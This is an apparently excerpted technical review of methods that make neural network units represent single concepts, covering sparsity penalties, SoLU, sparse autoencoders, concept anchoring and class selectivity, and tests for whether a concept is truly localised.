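The factor with σ limits inhibition to units with nearby positions in the layer. Positions in an ordinary fully connected layer have no meaning to begin with, but topographic training gives them one by placing related units next to each other. The other factor exempts units that earlier tasks rely on. Here αᵢ is the average size of the gradient of the loss with respect to unit i, measured after those tasks.

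Aljundi and colleagues wanted a network to learn one task after another without forgetting, so they used a penalty that leaves some units free for later tasks. They split the 100 classes of the image dataset CIFAR-100 into ten tasks and trained networks with 256 units per hidden layer. Average accuracy at the end was 55.1% without the penalty, 56.1% with local inhibition, and 63.3% when the penalty also spared important units, so most of the gain came from sparing those units. The penalty made activity much sparser. The results show that competition between units can be compatible with good accuracy, but not that it localises concepts, because the study did not check whether the units that stayed active matched any.

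### Softmax linear units

Competition can also go into the activation function itself. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic replaced the usual activation function in the MLPs of language models with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The softmax exponentiates each of a layer's inputs and divides by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive shares that add up to 1. SoLU multiplies each input by its share. If four units receive (4, 0, 0, 0), the first has a share of 0.95 and outputs 3.79. If they receive (2, 2, 2, 2), each has a share of 0.25 and outputs 0.5. Both input vectors have length 4, but the outputs have lengths 3.79 and 1. SoLU therefore leaves a concept carried by one unit almost unchanged, but removes three quarters of the strength of a concept spread evenly over four.

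The researchers compared an ordinary model with a SoLU model at each of five sizes, from one layer up to 64 layers and 50 billion parameters. They took 60 neurons from each model, 600 in all, and showed evaluators text on which each neuron fired strongly. The evaluators, who were members of the team, did not know which model a neuron came from. They quickly found a clear hypothesis for 35% of the neurons in the ordinary models and 60% in the SoLU models.

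Models with SoLU alone performed like ordinary models that were 30 to 50% smaller. An extra layer normalisation after the SoLU, which rescales the layer's activations to a standard spread, restored the lost performance and kept the gain in interpretability. But it also undid part of the competition, because when no unit dominates, all the activations are small and layer normalisation enlarges them again. Barez and colleagues describe this as smuggling, since the weakly active neurons remain polysemantic and still pass on many compressed features.

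Evaluators saw only text on which the neurons fired strongly, so the 60% figure gives some information about precision at a high threshold but little about weaker activations, where the researchers thought the other features had gone. Some of these features may even be harder to study than in an ordinary model. The rise from 35% is still good evidence that a network's design can align more concepts with its neurons, but it doesn't show that 60% of what the MLPs compute has become readable.

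### Negative biases and sparse weights

Jermyn and colleagues made toy networks more monosemantic without increasing the loss, and traced the difference largely to the biases. The more monosemantic solutions had moderately negative biases, and the researchers used this to engineer highly monosemantic networks. A negative bias works as a threshold. Suppose a unit has a weight of 1 for wheels, a weight of 0.4 for windows and a bias of −0.5. It outputs 0.5 for a wheel alone and 0 for a window alone. For a bus, which has both, it outputs 0.9, so the window still affects the output, but only when a wheel is also present. As with the L1 penalty, this works best when concepts seldom occur together. Jermyn and colleagues also found that adding neurons to each layer made the networks more monosemantic but required more computation.

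In 2025 OpenAI tried a constraint on the weights of transformers, the architecture behind most language models. After each training step, the method keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It starts with a dense network and gradually keeps fewer weights, until fewer than 1% are nonzero in the sparsest models. This might localise concepts because a local code can need fewer weights than a distributed one. In the wheel-and-window example, if the wheel and window signals arrive separately from the layer below, the local code needs two incoming weights and the distributed code needs four.

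According to Barez and colleagues, the neurons of these models are more monosemantic, and each receives input from far fewer others. The circuits for particular tasks are much smaller as a result. OpenAI tested the circuits by ablation and found them both necessary and sufficient for the task. Ablation gives better evidence than a set of top-activating texts because it shows what the model uses. Sparser models perform worse, although increasing model size improves this trade-off. Training also takes considerably more computation than usual, and the circuits are hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

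Whittington and colleagues tried an L1 penalty on the weights of their small networks, but it did not separate the factors. Their inputs were random mixtures of the factors, so a unit for a single factor needed just as many incoming weights as a mixed one. Sparse weights can help only if the concepts are already separate in the raw inputs or in an earlier layer.

### Dropout

The effect of dropout is contested. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, argue that it forces a network to use distributed representations because it punishes reliance on individual neurons, but they give no experiment to support this. Aljundi and colleagues similarly left dropout out of their comparison, on the grounds that it encourages redundancy and so uses up units that later tasks might need.

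Gale and colleagues counted the local units in small networks trained at different dropout rates. The networks had one hidden layer and had to produce a 50-bit pattern for each of ten classes. Each class contained 50 input strings, which shared a block of 50 ones and were otherwise random. A hidden unit counted as local if it passed the strict localist test with a gap of more than 0.05.

| Dropout rate | Networks trained | Mean number of local units | Fewest | Most |
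|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 220 | 18.4 | 8 | 34 |
| 20% | 310 | 16.1 | 4 | 29 |
| 50% | 260 | 20.7 | 7 | 41 |
| 70% | 250 | 34.5 | 15 | 57 |
| 90% | 250 | 73.8 | 0 | 125 |

Dropout clearly did not force these networks into fully distributed codes, but it did not always help local codes either. The mean fell slightly at 20% dropout, though by more than chance would explain with this many networks, and rose only a little at 50%. The large increases came at rates that people rarely use because they slow training.

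Gale and colleagues suggest that duplicate local units protect a network against noise. At 20% dropout, a fully distributed code loses about a fifth of its information at every step. A single local unit keeps all its information 80% of the time and loses all of it otherwise, but duplicates make a total loss much less likely. At 50% dropout, a class with one unit loses its signal in half of the training steps, while a class with three units loses it in an eighth.

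This explains most of the disagreement. Freiesleben and König are right to the extent that dropout works against having only one unit carry a concept. But a unit can still carry just one concept under dropout. At 90% dropout, the networks averaged about seven local units per class, each signalling only that class.

It is less clear how far these counts apply to ordinary classifiers. The data had a shared block built into every class, and local units disappeared when noise erased about 40% of it. They also became rare when the output layer had one unit per class, as is usual in image classifiers. And Gale and colleagues counted units for whole classes, so their results are not direct evidence about parts such as wheels.

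### Does separating concepts cost performance?

If networks mix concepts because mixing is efficient, then a penalty that separates them should make the network perform worse. In *Learning from Emergence*, Wang and colleagues (2024) argued that monosemantic neurons hurt performance, and reported that inhibiting them during training improved it.

Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, found that this result did not hold when they changed the model. They studied preference alignment, which trains a language model to give answers people prefer, and found that monosemanticity rose with the model's capacity. They then added a penalty on correlations between features, which made activations sparser and improved alignment results.

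The weak point in the second argument is that it uses low correlation as a proxy for monosemanticity. In the 45-degree example, the covariance of the two rotated units is half the difference between the variances of x₁ and x₂, which is zero because the two concepts are equally common. The rotated units are therefore uncorrelated, even though each mixes both concepts. A penalty on correlations may well be useful, but an improvement from it doesn't show that monosemanticity was the cause.

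Methods whose units somebody has inspected seem more informative, and they differ on whether monosemanticity hurts performance. Jermyn and colleagues got cleaner units in toy networks without hurting performance. SoLU hurt performance until layer normalisation let some of the mixing back in, and weight-sparse transformers have smaller circuits but perform worse. Plausibly, separating concepts does little harm to performance while a layer has units to spare, and much more when the network needs to store more concepts than it has units, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. There may therefore be no general answer to whether monosemanticity helps or hurts.

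### The same penalties in a second model

A sparse autoencoder avoids the trade-off because the penalty applies to a separate model, so the original network keeps its weights and performance. But a researcher then has to show that the autoencoder's features affect the network's computation.

The earliest SAEs of this kind used an L1 penalty, which has a side effect called shrinkage. Suppose a is the feature value that best reconstructs an activation, and the SAE chooses z to minimise (a − z)² + λz. The minimum is at z = a − λ/2, or at zero if a is smaller than λ/2. With λ at 0.2, a feature that should be 1 is 0.9 instead, and a feature that should be 0.08 becomes 0. Some features stop firing on any input, and researchers call these dead.

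L1 also encourages features for combinations. For example, an SAE with spare capacity might add a "bus" feature to its wheel and window features, which lowers the penalty no matter how rare buses are.

Top-k SAEs drop the L1 penalty. For each input they keep the k largest features and set the others to zero, so the features they keep don't shrink. With k at 2, an SAE for wheels and windows also gains nothing from a bus feature. But nothing in the training loss affects how active a feature is on inputs where it misses the top k. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, tried two penalties to change this. Both act on the activations before the selection. For one input, let a be the list of activations before selection and z the list after it:

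- The off-support penalty is the sum of a − z, which is the total activation of the features that the SAE did not select.
- The ratio penalty is ‖a‖₁/‖a‖₂, the sum of the activations divided by the length of the vector. It is 1 if a single feature is active and √n if n features are equally active.

Shrinking all activations by the same factor does not change the ratio, so it no longer lowers the penalty. Both penalties skip features that the SAE did not select for any input in the current batch. Without this exception, nothing would counteract the pressure on those features. In one comparison with the off-support penalty, removing the exception raised dead features from 40 to 2,514, out of 8,192.

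Jacquier and colleagues trained SAEs on the outputs of three image models (CLIP, SigLIP 2 and a vision transformer, or ViT), using two datasets and three values of k. Their monosemanticity score is the average similarity between the images that activate a feature, with more weight on strong activations. Three of the 18 settings show the range of the results:

| Image model, dataset and k | No extra penalty | Off-support penalty | Ratio penalty |
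|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, Open Images, k = 32 | 0.189 | 0.290 | 0.265 |
| CLIP, ImageNet, k = 64 | 0.464 | 0.505 | 0.483 |
| SigLIP 2, ImageNet, k = 32 | 0.586 | 0.594 | 0.586 |

The SAEs reconstructed the activations about as well as before, and sometimes slightly better. The off-support penalty had the higher score in all 18 settings. The bus example suggests a possible reason, which Jacquier and colleagues did not test. The ratio penalty is 1.41 when a bus is represented by two equally active features and 1 when it is represented by a single feature, so the SAE again has an incentive to add features for combinations. The off-support penalty does not apply to the selected features. However, the ratio penalty concentrates more of the information in the few strongest features, so an SAE trained with it loses less accuracy when fewer than k features are kept later.

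These scores probably overstate the penalties' benefit a little. Jacquier and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty to maximise the monosemanticity score on validation images, and they measured image similarity with the same model whose outputs the SAE was trained to reconstruct. As an independent check, they also used ImageNet's labels to calculate, for each feature, the share of its activating images that came from its most common class. For the ViT at k = 32, the off-support penalty raised the average share from 0.24 to 0.38, a considerable improvement, but most of the images that activate a typical feature still come from other classes. Some of those features may be poor, and others may respond to something that many classes share, such as wheels.

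## Penalties that assign a chosen concept to a chosen unit

A designer who has labels can specify a unit that should respond to wheels by adding a term to the loss that compares activations with the labels. The penalties described so far don't allow this. Some of these terms fix both the unit and the concept in advance. Others fix only the number of units per class, or just favour units that respond to one class more than to the rest.

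### Target activations for named units

Buza (2019), in *Encouraging an Appropriate Representation Simplifies Training of Neural Networks*, proposed training a network so that a small share of its hidden units match predefined concepts. A traffic-sign classifier with thousands of hidden units might have a few for triangles, octagons or the letter S. One way to get them, Buza suggested, is a regularisation term that penalises these units when they have the wrong activation. Buza gave no formula, but the simplest version would be

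total loss = task loss + λ Σₖ (hₖ − cₖ)²

where k runs over the named units, hₖ is the activation of unit k, and cₖ is 1 if the input has that unit's concept and 0 if it doesn't. This fixes both the unit and the concept. In the wheel-and-window classifier, the sum is 0 for the local code on every photograph. For the distributed code it is 2 on a bicycle or a house and 8 on a bus. The local code therefore has the lower penalty however common buses are, which was not true of the L1 penalty.

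In the experiments, Buza used a more drastic method, which was to train the two halves of a network separately. The task was to translate the numbers from 0 to 9,999 from English words into German words, and the network had three hidden layers of 1,000, 40 and 1,000 units. Forty units are enough to give each possible digit in each of the four places its own unit, so that one unit stands for "the second digit is 7", for example. Buza trained the first half to produce this code and the second half to turn the code into German, then joined them. The joined network translated 95.8% of the test numbers exactly, while the same network trained in the usual way translated none. When the task was to write out images of handwritten four-digit numbers in English, the joined network got 74.9% right and the network trained in the usual way again got none. Buza attributes many of the remaining translation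 errors to spelling, but the published examples also include 225 translated as 25 and 8,000 as 8,800.

So assigning concepts to units greatly improved accuracy here, although Buza also found that deeper networks did about as well without assigned concepts. The hidden targets helped a network that ordinary training had failed to fit, and their effect on a network that already works is unclear. They also required the right value for all 40 units on every training example, which is easy to provide for numbers but laborious for photographs. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, point out the same labelling burden in concept bottleneck models, which predict a set of labelled concepts in a middle layer and calculate the answer from those.

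### Raising or lowering class selectivity

Every classification dataset already has one kind of label, the classes. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, used these to control how selective a network's units are:

total loss = task loss − α × mean class selectivity index

The index compares a unit's mean activation for its top class with its mean activation for all the other classes. Leavitt and Morcos average it over the units in each layer and then over the layers, excluding the output layer. Training with a positive α makes the units more selective, and training with a negative α makes them less selective. The penalty does not assign particular classes to particular units, so each unit can specialise in any class.

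They trained three image classifiers, 20 times for each value of α. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten.

| Network and dataset | Mean index at α = 0 | Effect of lowering selectivity | Effect of raising selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | Accuracy rises from 51.6% to 53.6% at an index of 0.22 | Accuracy falls at every α tested, to about 25% at α = 5 |
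| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | No loss at an index of about 0.09, and a loss of about 2 points near 0 | Loss of about 5 points at α = 0.7 |
| VGG16-like network, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | Loss of 0.5 points at an index of about 0.07, and of about 1 point at 0.03 | Accuracy falls even at the smallest α tested, 0.1 |

Removing most of the class selectivity from these networks reduced their accuracy only slightly, and removing some of it made ResNet18 more accurate. Any increase in selectivity made all of them less accurate.

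A network might lower its selectivity index just by rotating its code, which would make combinations of units selective instead of single units. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the rotation that made its axes most selective. On average, this maximum selectivity also fell as α became more negative, so rotation can't explain the whole effect. In the last two convolutional layers, though, it hardly changed, which means class information was still available there in combinations of units.

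Leavitt and Morcos also tested whether dead units explained the loss of accuracy from raising selectivity. In ResNet20, a positive α left many units dead, which could be expected to cause more mistakes. They replaced ReLU with leaky ReLU, which keeps units from dying by letting a fraction of each negative input through. Accuracy still collapsed, even though no units died.

In their study of robustness, Leavitt and Morcos took networks trained with the same loss and tested them on images with corruptions such as motion blur or a change in brightness. The less selective networks did better, by up to 4 points for ResNet18. The more selective networks did better on adversarial images, in which an attacker uses the network's gradients to find small pixel changes that cause mistakes. They found that a small change in the input affects the output more when selectivity is low, which an attacker can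 exploit. Forced selectivity therefore lowers accuracy on clean and corrupted images but gives some protection against attacks.

### A limited number of filters per class

Kasioumis, Townsend and Inakoshi (2021), in *Elite BackProp*, proposed a penalty that fixes only K, the number of filters (channels) that may respond freely to each class. During training, the method adds up each filter's activations on the images of each class. The K filters with the highest totals are that class's elite, and the penalty applies to all the others:

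R = Σᵢ Σⱼ w(j, cᵢ) Aᵢⱼ

Here Aᵢⱼ is the average activation of filter j over image i, and cᵢ is the image's class. The weight w is 0 if filter j belongs to the elite of that class. Otherwise it is the filter's total for the class divided by the total of the K-th filter. If the K-th filter has a total of 100 on forest roads, a filter with 90 gets a weight of 0.9 and one with 10 gets 0.1. The penalty is therefore strongest for filters that narrowly missed the elite, which sharpens the boundary between elite and other filters.

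Kasioumis and colleagues let a filter be in the elite of several classes so that classes can share parts. For example, the forest roads, highways and streets in one of their datasets can all have trees, and one tree filter is more useful than three. The class selectivity term, by contrast, is lowest when each unit responds to a single class.

Kasioumis and colleagues started from VGG-16, already trained on the image dataset ImageNet, and applied the penalty to its last convolutional layer. With K at 25, accuracy on the road images was 89.5%, compared with 87.5% without the penalty. On six kinds of animals it was 89.2%, compared with 86.5%. Another sparsity method, which keeps only the strongest activations in a layer, reached 91.9% on the animals. The comparison with the unpenalised network somewhat favours the penalised networks, because the researchers chose K and λ by validation accuracy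 and the unpenalised network had no such settings to tune.

Activity became much sparser, and Kasioumis and colleagues could describe the network's decisions with fewer rules. It is less certain that each elite filter represents one concept. The penalty would also be zero if the same 25 filters were elite for all three road classes and every other filter were silent. Those 25 filters could then easily separate the three classes with a fully distributed code. The evidence that this did not happen consists of pictures for selected filters, one of which responded to trees, roads and cyclists before the treatment and only to trees afterwards. This is encouraging, but precision and recall for labelled trees would have been better evidence.

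### Anchoring red to one axis

The methods above need a label for every training example. Fraser and Wielopolski tried to manage with very few. Their test network is an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then rebuilds it. The input is a colour, given as amounts of red, green and blue, and the compressed version is a vector of four or five activations, which the network scales to length 1. They chose the first of these activations for the concept "red". For an example with the label "red", the loss includes

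λ (1 − z₁)

where z₁ is the first activation after scaling. This term is zero only when the vector is (1, 0, 0, 0). It fixes a direction in advance, and because the direction lies along an axis, it also fixes a unit. Examples without the label are free to go elsewhere. For all examples, a separate term discourages the network from giving different colours almost the same vector. It averages the 100th power of the cosine between pairs of vectors, which is 0.37 for a cosine of 0.99 and practically zero for a cosine of 0.9.

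Fraser and Wielopolski assigned the labels at random, with a probability of 8% for pure red and much less for other colours. On average, 83 of the 96,064 examples in a training run had the label, or less than 0.1%. The supervision was less sparse than it sounds, because the examples were drawn repeatedly from a grid of only 512 colours. Each colour came up about 188 times, so pure red alone received about 15 labels.

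They then tried to remove red in two ways. Suppression subtracts the red component from the vector while the network is running, and leaves the weights as they are. Weight ablation permanently sets to zero the weights into and out of the red unit, after which the network scales the remaining activations to length 1 as usual. The table gives the resulting increase in the mean squared error of the rebuilt colour, which was 0.00 for all these colours before the intervention:

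| Colour | Anchor only, suppression | Anchor only, ablation | Anchor and repulsion, suppression | Anchor and repulsion, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For comparison, the error for red would be 0.25 if the network always output middle grey, and 0.33 on average if it output a random colour. Both interventions therefore removed red about as thoroughly as one could expect.

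In the network with only an anchor, ablation also destroyed cyan, the opposite of red. The anchor put red at the positive end of the axis, but nothing stopped the network from using the negative end for something else, as with a neuron that has two poles. Suppression spared cyan because it acts only on positive red components. To keep the axis free for red, Fraser and Wielopolski added terms that push all colours away from the red unit and from the negative end of its axis. These terms are strong early in training, and the anchor strengthens later and pulls red into the empty space. With these terms, ablation removed red and left cyan intact.

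The table shows one network of each design, chosen for its selectivity from 60 training runs, so these are favourable cases. Fraser and Wielopolski measured selectivity as the share of variation in error that a colour's similarity to red explained. Over all 60 runs, this was 0.95 ± 0.02 for suppression in the anchored design and 0.86 ± 0.15 for ablation in the design with repulsion, compared with 0.99 and 0.98 for the chosen networks. More importantly, they report no control without an anchor. One could train an ordinary autoencoder, use the same 83 labels to find its red direction afterwards, and remove that direction. Without this comparison, the experiment shows that anchoring works for colours, but not that it works better than finding the direction after training.

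Anchoring did not visibly reduce accuracy, since the errors before the intervention round to zero. But the task is easy, because a colour has three independent components and a vector of four activations with a fixed length has exactly three degrees of freedom. Even the smaller network therefore did not need to discard any colour information. However, anchoring made training harder. Fraser and Wielopolski found no fixed values of λ that worked, and had to tune by hand how the strength of each term changed during training.

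Gradient routing has the same goal but uses no penalty. Instead, it masks weight updates so that labelled examples change only a chosen part of the network. According to *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, Fraser and Wielopolski's later account of their method, it also works with imperfect labels and lets a researcher ablate the localised capability afterwards.

### A locality dial for language models

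The psychologist's term "localist" has also reappeared in work on language models. Diederich (2025), in *Localist LLMs*, proposes a "locality dial", a set of coefficients that control how narrowly a transformer's attention heads choose the words they draw information from. The main penalty is

Σₕ Σᵢ αₕᵢ (‖W_Q,ₕᵢ‖ + ‖W_K,ₕᵢ‖)

where h runs over the attention heads and i over blocks of the input. W_Q and W_K are the query and key weights, which determine how much attention one position pays to another. The norm ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in a group. A penalty of this kind, called group sparsity, tends to set whole groups of weights to zero instead of shrinking all of them a little. Diederich argues that if the coefficients are large enough, each head attends almost exclusively to one block.

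Diederich (2025), in *First Experiments with Localist Language Models*, tested the idea by training five two-layer transformers on Wikipedia text, each at a different locality setting from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The entropy of attention, which measures how widely it spreads, was 7.18 bits at 0 and 5.36 bits at 1. The model trained at 0.6 predicted best, with 84.7% of next words correct and a perplexity of 4.65, meaning it was on average as uncertain as if choosing among 4.65 equally likely words.

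Entropy fell, but by much less than the theory predicts. An entropy of 5.36 bits corresponds to attention spread evenly over 41 positions. The blocks in this experiment were only five positions long, so attention confined to one block would have an entropy of at most 2.32 bits. The prediction scores are also hard to believe for a model with 23 million parameters trained on about two million words, possibly because the model could see some of the words it had to predict. The blocks were runs of consecutive positions, so the penalty localises attention on stretches of text and does not assign a concept to a hidden unit.

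### Units that match their labels but do no work

A penalty on a unit's activation affects the weights that lead into the unit but has no direct effect on the weights that lead out. The unit can therefore end up like the idle copy of the wheel unit described earlier, which matched every label but had no effect on the network's answers.

Suppose the two-unit classifier with the distributed code gets a third unit, and a penalty makes h₃ equal to 1 when there is a wheel and 0 when there is none. The output layer now has two sources for the wheel signal. It can read h₃, or it can calculate (2h₁ − h₂)/3 from the old units as before. It can also mix the two in any proportion s:

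wheel signal = s × h₃ + (1 − s) × (2h₁ − h₂)/3

Every value of s gives the same answers, the same task loss and the same penalty. The network relies entirely on the new unit if s is 1 and not at all if s is 0. If s is 0.1, ablating the unit lowers the bus score of a bus from 1 to 0.9, and the network still recognises the bus. The value of s therefore depends on the starting weights and the course of training. The output layer may well come to rely on a clean wheel signal that is available early, but nothing guarantees this.

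As with other penalties on the size of activations, a network trained with Elite BackProp can also make up for smaller activations with larger outgoing weights. Kasioumis and colleagues therefore recommend penalising those weights too. They left this penalty out of their main experiments to keep the comparison with other methods fair, and saw no significant difference when they tried it. The class selectivity index is a ratio, so a unit's index stays the same if all its activations shrink by a factor of a thousand. Leavitt and Morcos checked for nearly silent units by counting the images that gave a unit a non-zero activation. At α = 0.7, most units in ResNet20 still responded to over 80% of the images. This rules out units that are silent on most images, but it does not rule out units that respond to many images very weakly.

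One remedy is to design the network so that it can't pass the information through other units. In Buza's translator, all information about the number passes through the 40 units, each of which has a target, so the second half of the network has to use them. The colour autoencoder also has a narrow middle layer, but only one of its units has a target. Because the layer's activation vector has a fixed length of 1, the other activations must be 0 when z₁ is 1, so an example that fully satisfies the anchor has no copy of "red" elsewhere in that layer. The ablation results confirm that the network relied on the red unit.

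The fixed length also makes anchors hard to use for concepts that are only part of an input. If "wheel" has the first axis and "window" the second, the natural vector for a bus is (0.71, 0.71), which makes each anchor term 0.29. The wheel term can reach zero only if the network discards the window. Pure red avoids this problem because it contains no other colour, but few photographs contain only a wheel. Fraser and Wielopolski suggest applying the terms only weakly in language models, which would reduce this conflict but make copies of the concept elsewhere more likely.

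Even when the network uses the unit, the unit may represent a different concept from the one it is labelled with, as in the earlier example of planes and shiny tubes. Fraser and Wielopolski cite evidence of a similar problem in concept bottleneck models, whose concept units did not always depend on meaningful features of the input.

### Is forced localisation worth its cost?

The argument for assigning concepts to units during training, which Fraser and Wielopolski make most fully in *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, has four premises:

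- A small number of concepts matter so much that people need to be able to find and control them.
- A search of the finished network can miss some of the places where it represents a concept.
- A penalty during training can put the concept in a known place, and the network will rely on it there.
- The loss in performance is small compared with the benefit.

The claim that only a few concepts matter is plausible for safety. Anthropic researchers found millions of SAE features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and only a small subset were related to safety. But the designer has to know before training which concepts will matter, and has to be able to label them. Deception is much harder to define than red, and the designer can't anchor a concept that nobody thought of in advance.

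Fraser and Wielopolski use the Golden Gate Bridge to illustrate the weakness of searching for a concept. Suppose a researcher finds features that increase a model's mentions of the bridge when amplified and reduce them when suppressed. These features have an effect, but the researcher may have missed others. The worry is reasonable, but searching is still necessary with anchoring because a network with an assigned wheel unit may have a second wheel signal elsewhere, as the example with s shows.

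The least secure part of the argument is the claim that the network will rely on the assigned unit. An autoencoder with a five-unit middle layer did, but a transformer has many ways to bypass a unit, because residual connections carry information past each layer and attention can retrieve it from other words. Fraser and Wielopolski acknowledge this and list transformers as the next thing to try.

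The experiments by Leavitt and Morcos give the most direct evidence of how this penalty affects accuracy. When all units were forced to be more class-selective, even the weakest penalty lowered accuracy, and strong ones lowered it drastically. The experiments also undermine the idea that selectivity is good for a network in itself, because ResNet18 improved when it lost some. Anyone who wants to localise everything with this penalty should expect lower accuracy.

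The results are weaker evidence against localising parts such as wheels. If k out of C equally common classes always have a certain part and the others never do, a perfect detector for that part has an index of

(C − k) / (C + k − 2)

With 200 classes, 20 of which have wheels, this is 0.83. The average unit in ResNet18 had an index of 0.35, the same as a perfect detector for something that about 97 of the 200 classes share. In principle, the network could have raised its index much higher by developing cleaner part detectors. But the penalty keeps rewarding higher selectivity until each unit responds to only one class and classes no longer share part detectors. Accuracy may have fallen because making part detectors cleaner reduces it, or because the network lost the part detectors its classes had shared. Leavitt and Morcos measured selectivity for classes, not parts, so their data can't separate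 these explanations.

Loss of sharing would explain why raising selectivity in just the first three layers reduced accuracy, since early units typically detect edges and textures that almost every class has. It is a less obvious explanation for the last three layers, where accuracy also fell immediately, because units there might be expected to tolerate class selectivity best. Elite BackProp also fits the explanation, since it allows sharing and did not measurably reduce accuracy, but it was tested on only three or six classes and started from a network pretrained on ImageNet.

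Anchoring a handful of concepts constrains the network much less, because every other unit can develop as it would have anyway. The loss in performance should therefore depend on how many concepts the designer anchors and how much they overlap. Fraser and Wielopolski expect competing anchors to reduce performance at some point, but they have not yet measured where.

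## How to test whether a concept is localised

If a network trained with one of these penalties has a unit with high precision and recall for wheels, the concept may still not be localised in that unit. Random mixtures of units might detect wheels just as well, the test photographs might contain no other objects that resemble wheels, other units might carry the same signal, or the unit might have no effect on the network's output. Each possibility requires a different test to rule it out.

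### Rotating the layer

With 256 units and over a thousand labels, some units will match a label by luck. Bau and colleagues therefore tested whether random mixtures of units would match as many concepts as the units themselves. Their random rotation of the layer removed 80% of the concepts that matched a channel. If most directions in the layer matched some concept, the rotated channels would have matched about as many concepts as the original ones.

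A rotation preserves the layer's information, and Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) showed in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* that a network can learn from rotated activations. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet that classifies photographs of places and retrained the upper layers from scratch. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with rotated ones. Some mixtures of units looked like good head detectors when judged by the images that activated them most, and only their IoU over the whole dataset revealed their lower quality.

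The result of a rotation test depends on the list of labels. If we rotate the local wheel-and-window code by 45 degrees, the first unit is positive for bicycles, houses and buses, and the second only for bicycles. The best IoU for "wheel" falls from 1 to 0.67. But the first unit now detects man-made things perfectly, and the second does the same for bicycles. If the list had those two labels instead of "wheel" and "window", the rotated code would score higher than the original. Such accidental matches are much less likely when rotation mixes 256 channels.

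The result also depends on whether the layer ends in an activation function. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) describes the same experiment on three image networks. Rotation reduced the number of interpretable units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but not in a ResNet-50 without the final ReLU of each block or in a ConvNeXt, which also has no activation function there. The last two networks had far fewer interpretable units to begin with. This fits Elhage and colleagues' argument that functions like ReLU make the units' own axes special.

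### Shuffled data and untrained networks

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, compare a unit's scores with the scores that randomised data would give. Their index measures the opposite of localisation, namely how clearly a unit's strongest inputs fall into several distinct groups. For each channel, they take the 50 image patches that activate it most, convert them to vectors with the image model CLIP, and sort the vectors into two to five clusters. They then calculate three scores:

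- Separation is high if the clusters are compact and far apart.
- Class alignment is high if the clusters match the class labels of the images.
- Distinctness is high if each cluster's best text description fits much better than its second best.

They recalculate each score 20 times on randomised data, which gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and convert the real score to

calibrated score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score − μ)/σ))

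The index is the product of the three calibrated scores. Calibration maps a chance-level score to 0.5, so the index is 0.125 if all three scores are at chance and 0.68 if all three are two standard deviations above chance.

Gupta and Kumar applied the index to two late stages of a ResNet-50, called layer 3 and layer 4. The table shows how often a real channel would score higher than a randomised one, where 0.5 means no difference:

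| Score | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full index | 0.940 | 0.987 |
| Separation | 0.960 | 1.000 |
| Class alignment | 0.890 | 0.934 |
| Distinctness | 0.820 | 0.874 |

The median channel in layer 4 had a higher index than three quarters of the channels in layer 3. One layer 4 channel responded to column-like structures and foliage in nearly equal shares. Another, which responded to dog faces, had a lower index.

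The class alignment result is convincing, because shuffling the cluster labels shows how well clusters match classes by chance. Gupta and Kumar's separation result is unconvincing. They say they randomised the CLIP vectors by rotating them, but a rotation preserves all distances, and the separation score depends only on distances. This procedure should find no difference, so the reported 1.000 must have another source. The index is also too unstable for ranking individual units. Rankings based on 40 patches had a correlation of only about 0.42 with those based on 50.

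For ten units with a high index, the next experiment replaced the most activating patch in an image. A patch from the same cluster raised the unit's activation, and a patch from another of the unit's clusters lowered it. This shows that the cluster affects the unit's activation. It doesn't show whether the unit affects the network's answer. The drop is odd, because a unit that responds to both columns and foliage should stay active when one replaces the other.

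These comparisons randomise labels and vectors but leave the network's weights unchanged, so they can't show that training produced the groups. Photographs and text have structure, and even a unit with random weights may respond mainly to vertical stripes, for example. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights. In many settings, the interpretability scores were similar to those from trained models. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network but fixed parts of the SAE at random values, and interpretability fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. Both results concern SAE features, but tests on units also need a control with random weights. Without it, a researcher may conclude that a network has learned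 a concept when the data alone would produce the score.

### One unit against several

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a layer's activations whether the input has a concept. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) limits the probe to k neurons and varies k. In the rotated wheel-and-window code, with the four kinds of photograph equally common, the best one-unit probe has an F1-score of 0.8 for wheels, and a probe with both units scores 1. In the local code, a one-unit probe scores 1. Comparing scores for different values of k prevents a researcher from treating a unit as the whole representation when it carries only part of it.

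Gurnee and colleagues trained such probes for more than 100 concepts in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They found single neurons that were active almost only in one context, such as French text or code written in Go. Individual neurons were less specific to compound words. For "social security", three neurons in one layer each responded to the phrase but also to many unrelated phrases, some of which activated them more strongly. The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else.

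If a probe performs much better with three neurons than with one, that doesn't prove that the neurons mix unrelated concepts. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a model that has separate neurons for "living", "female" and "plays soccer". A probe for living female soccer players would need all three, even if each neuron were monosemantic.

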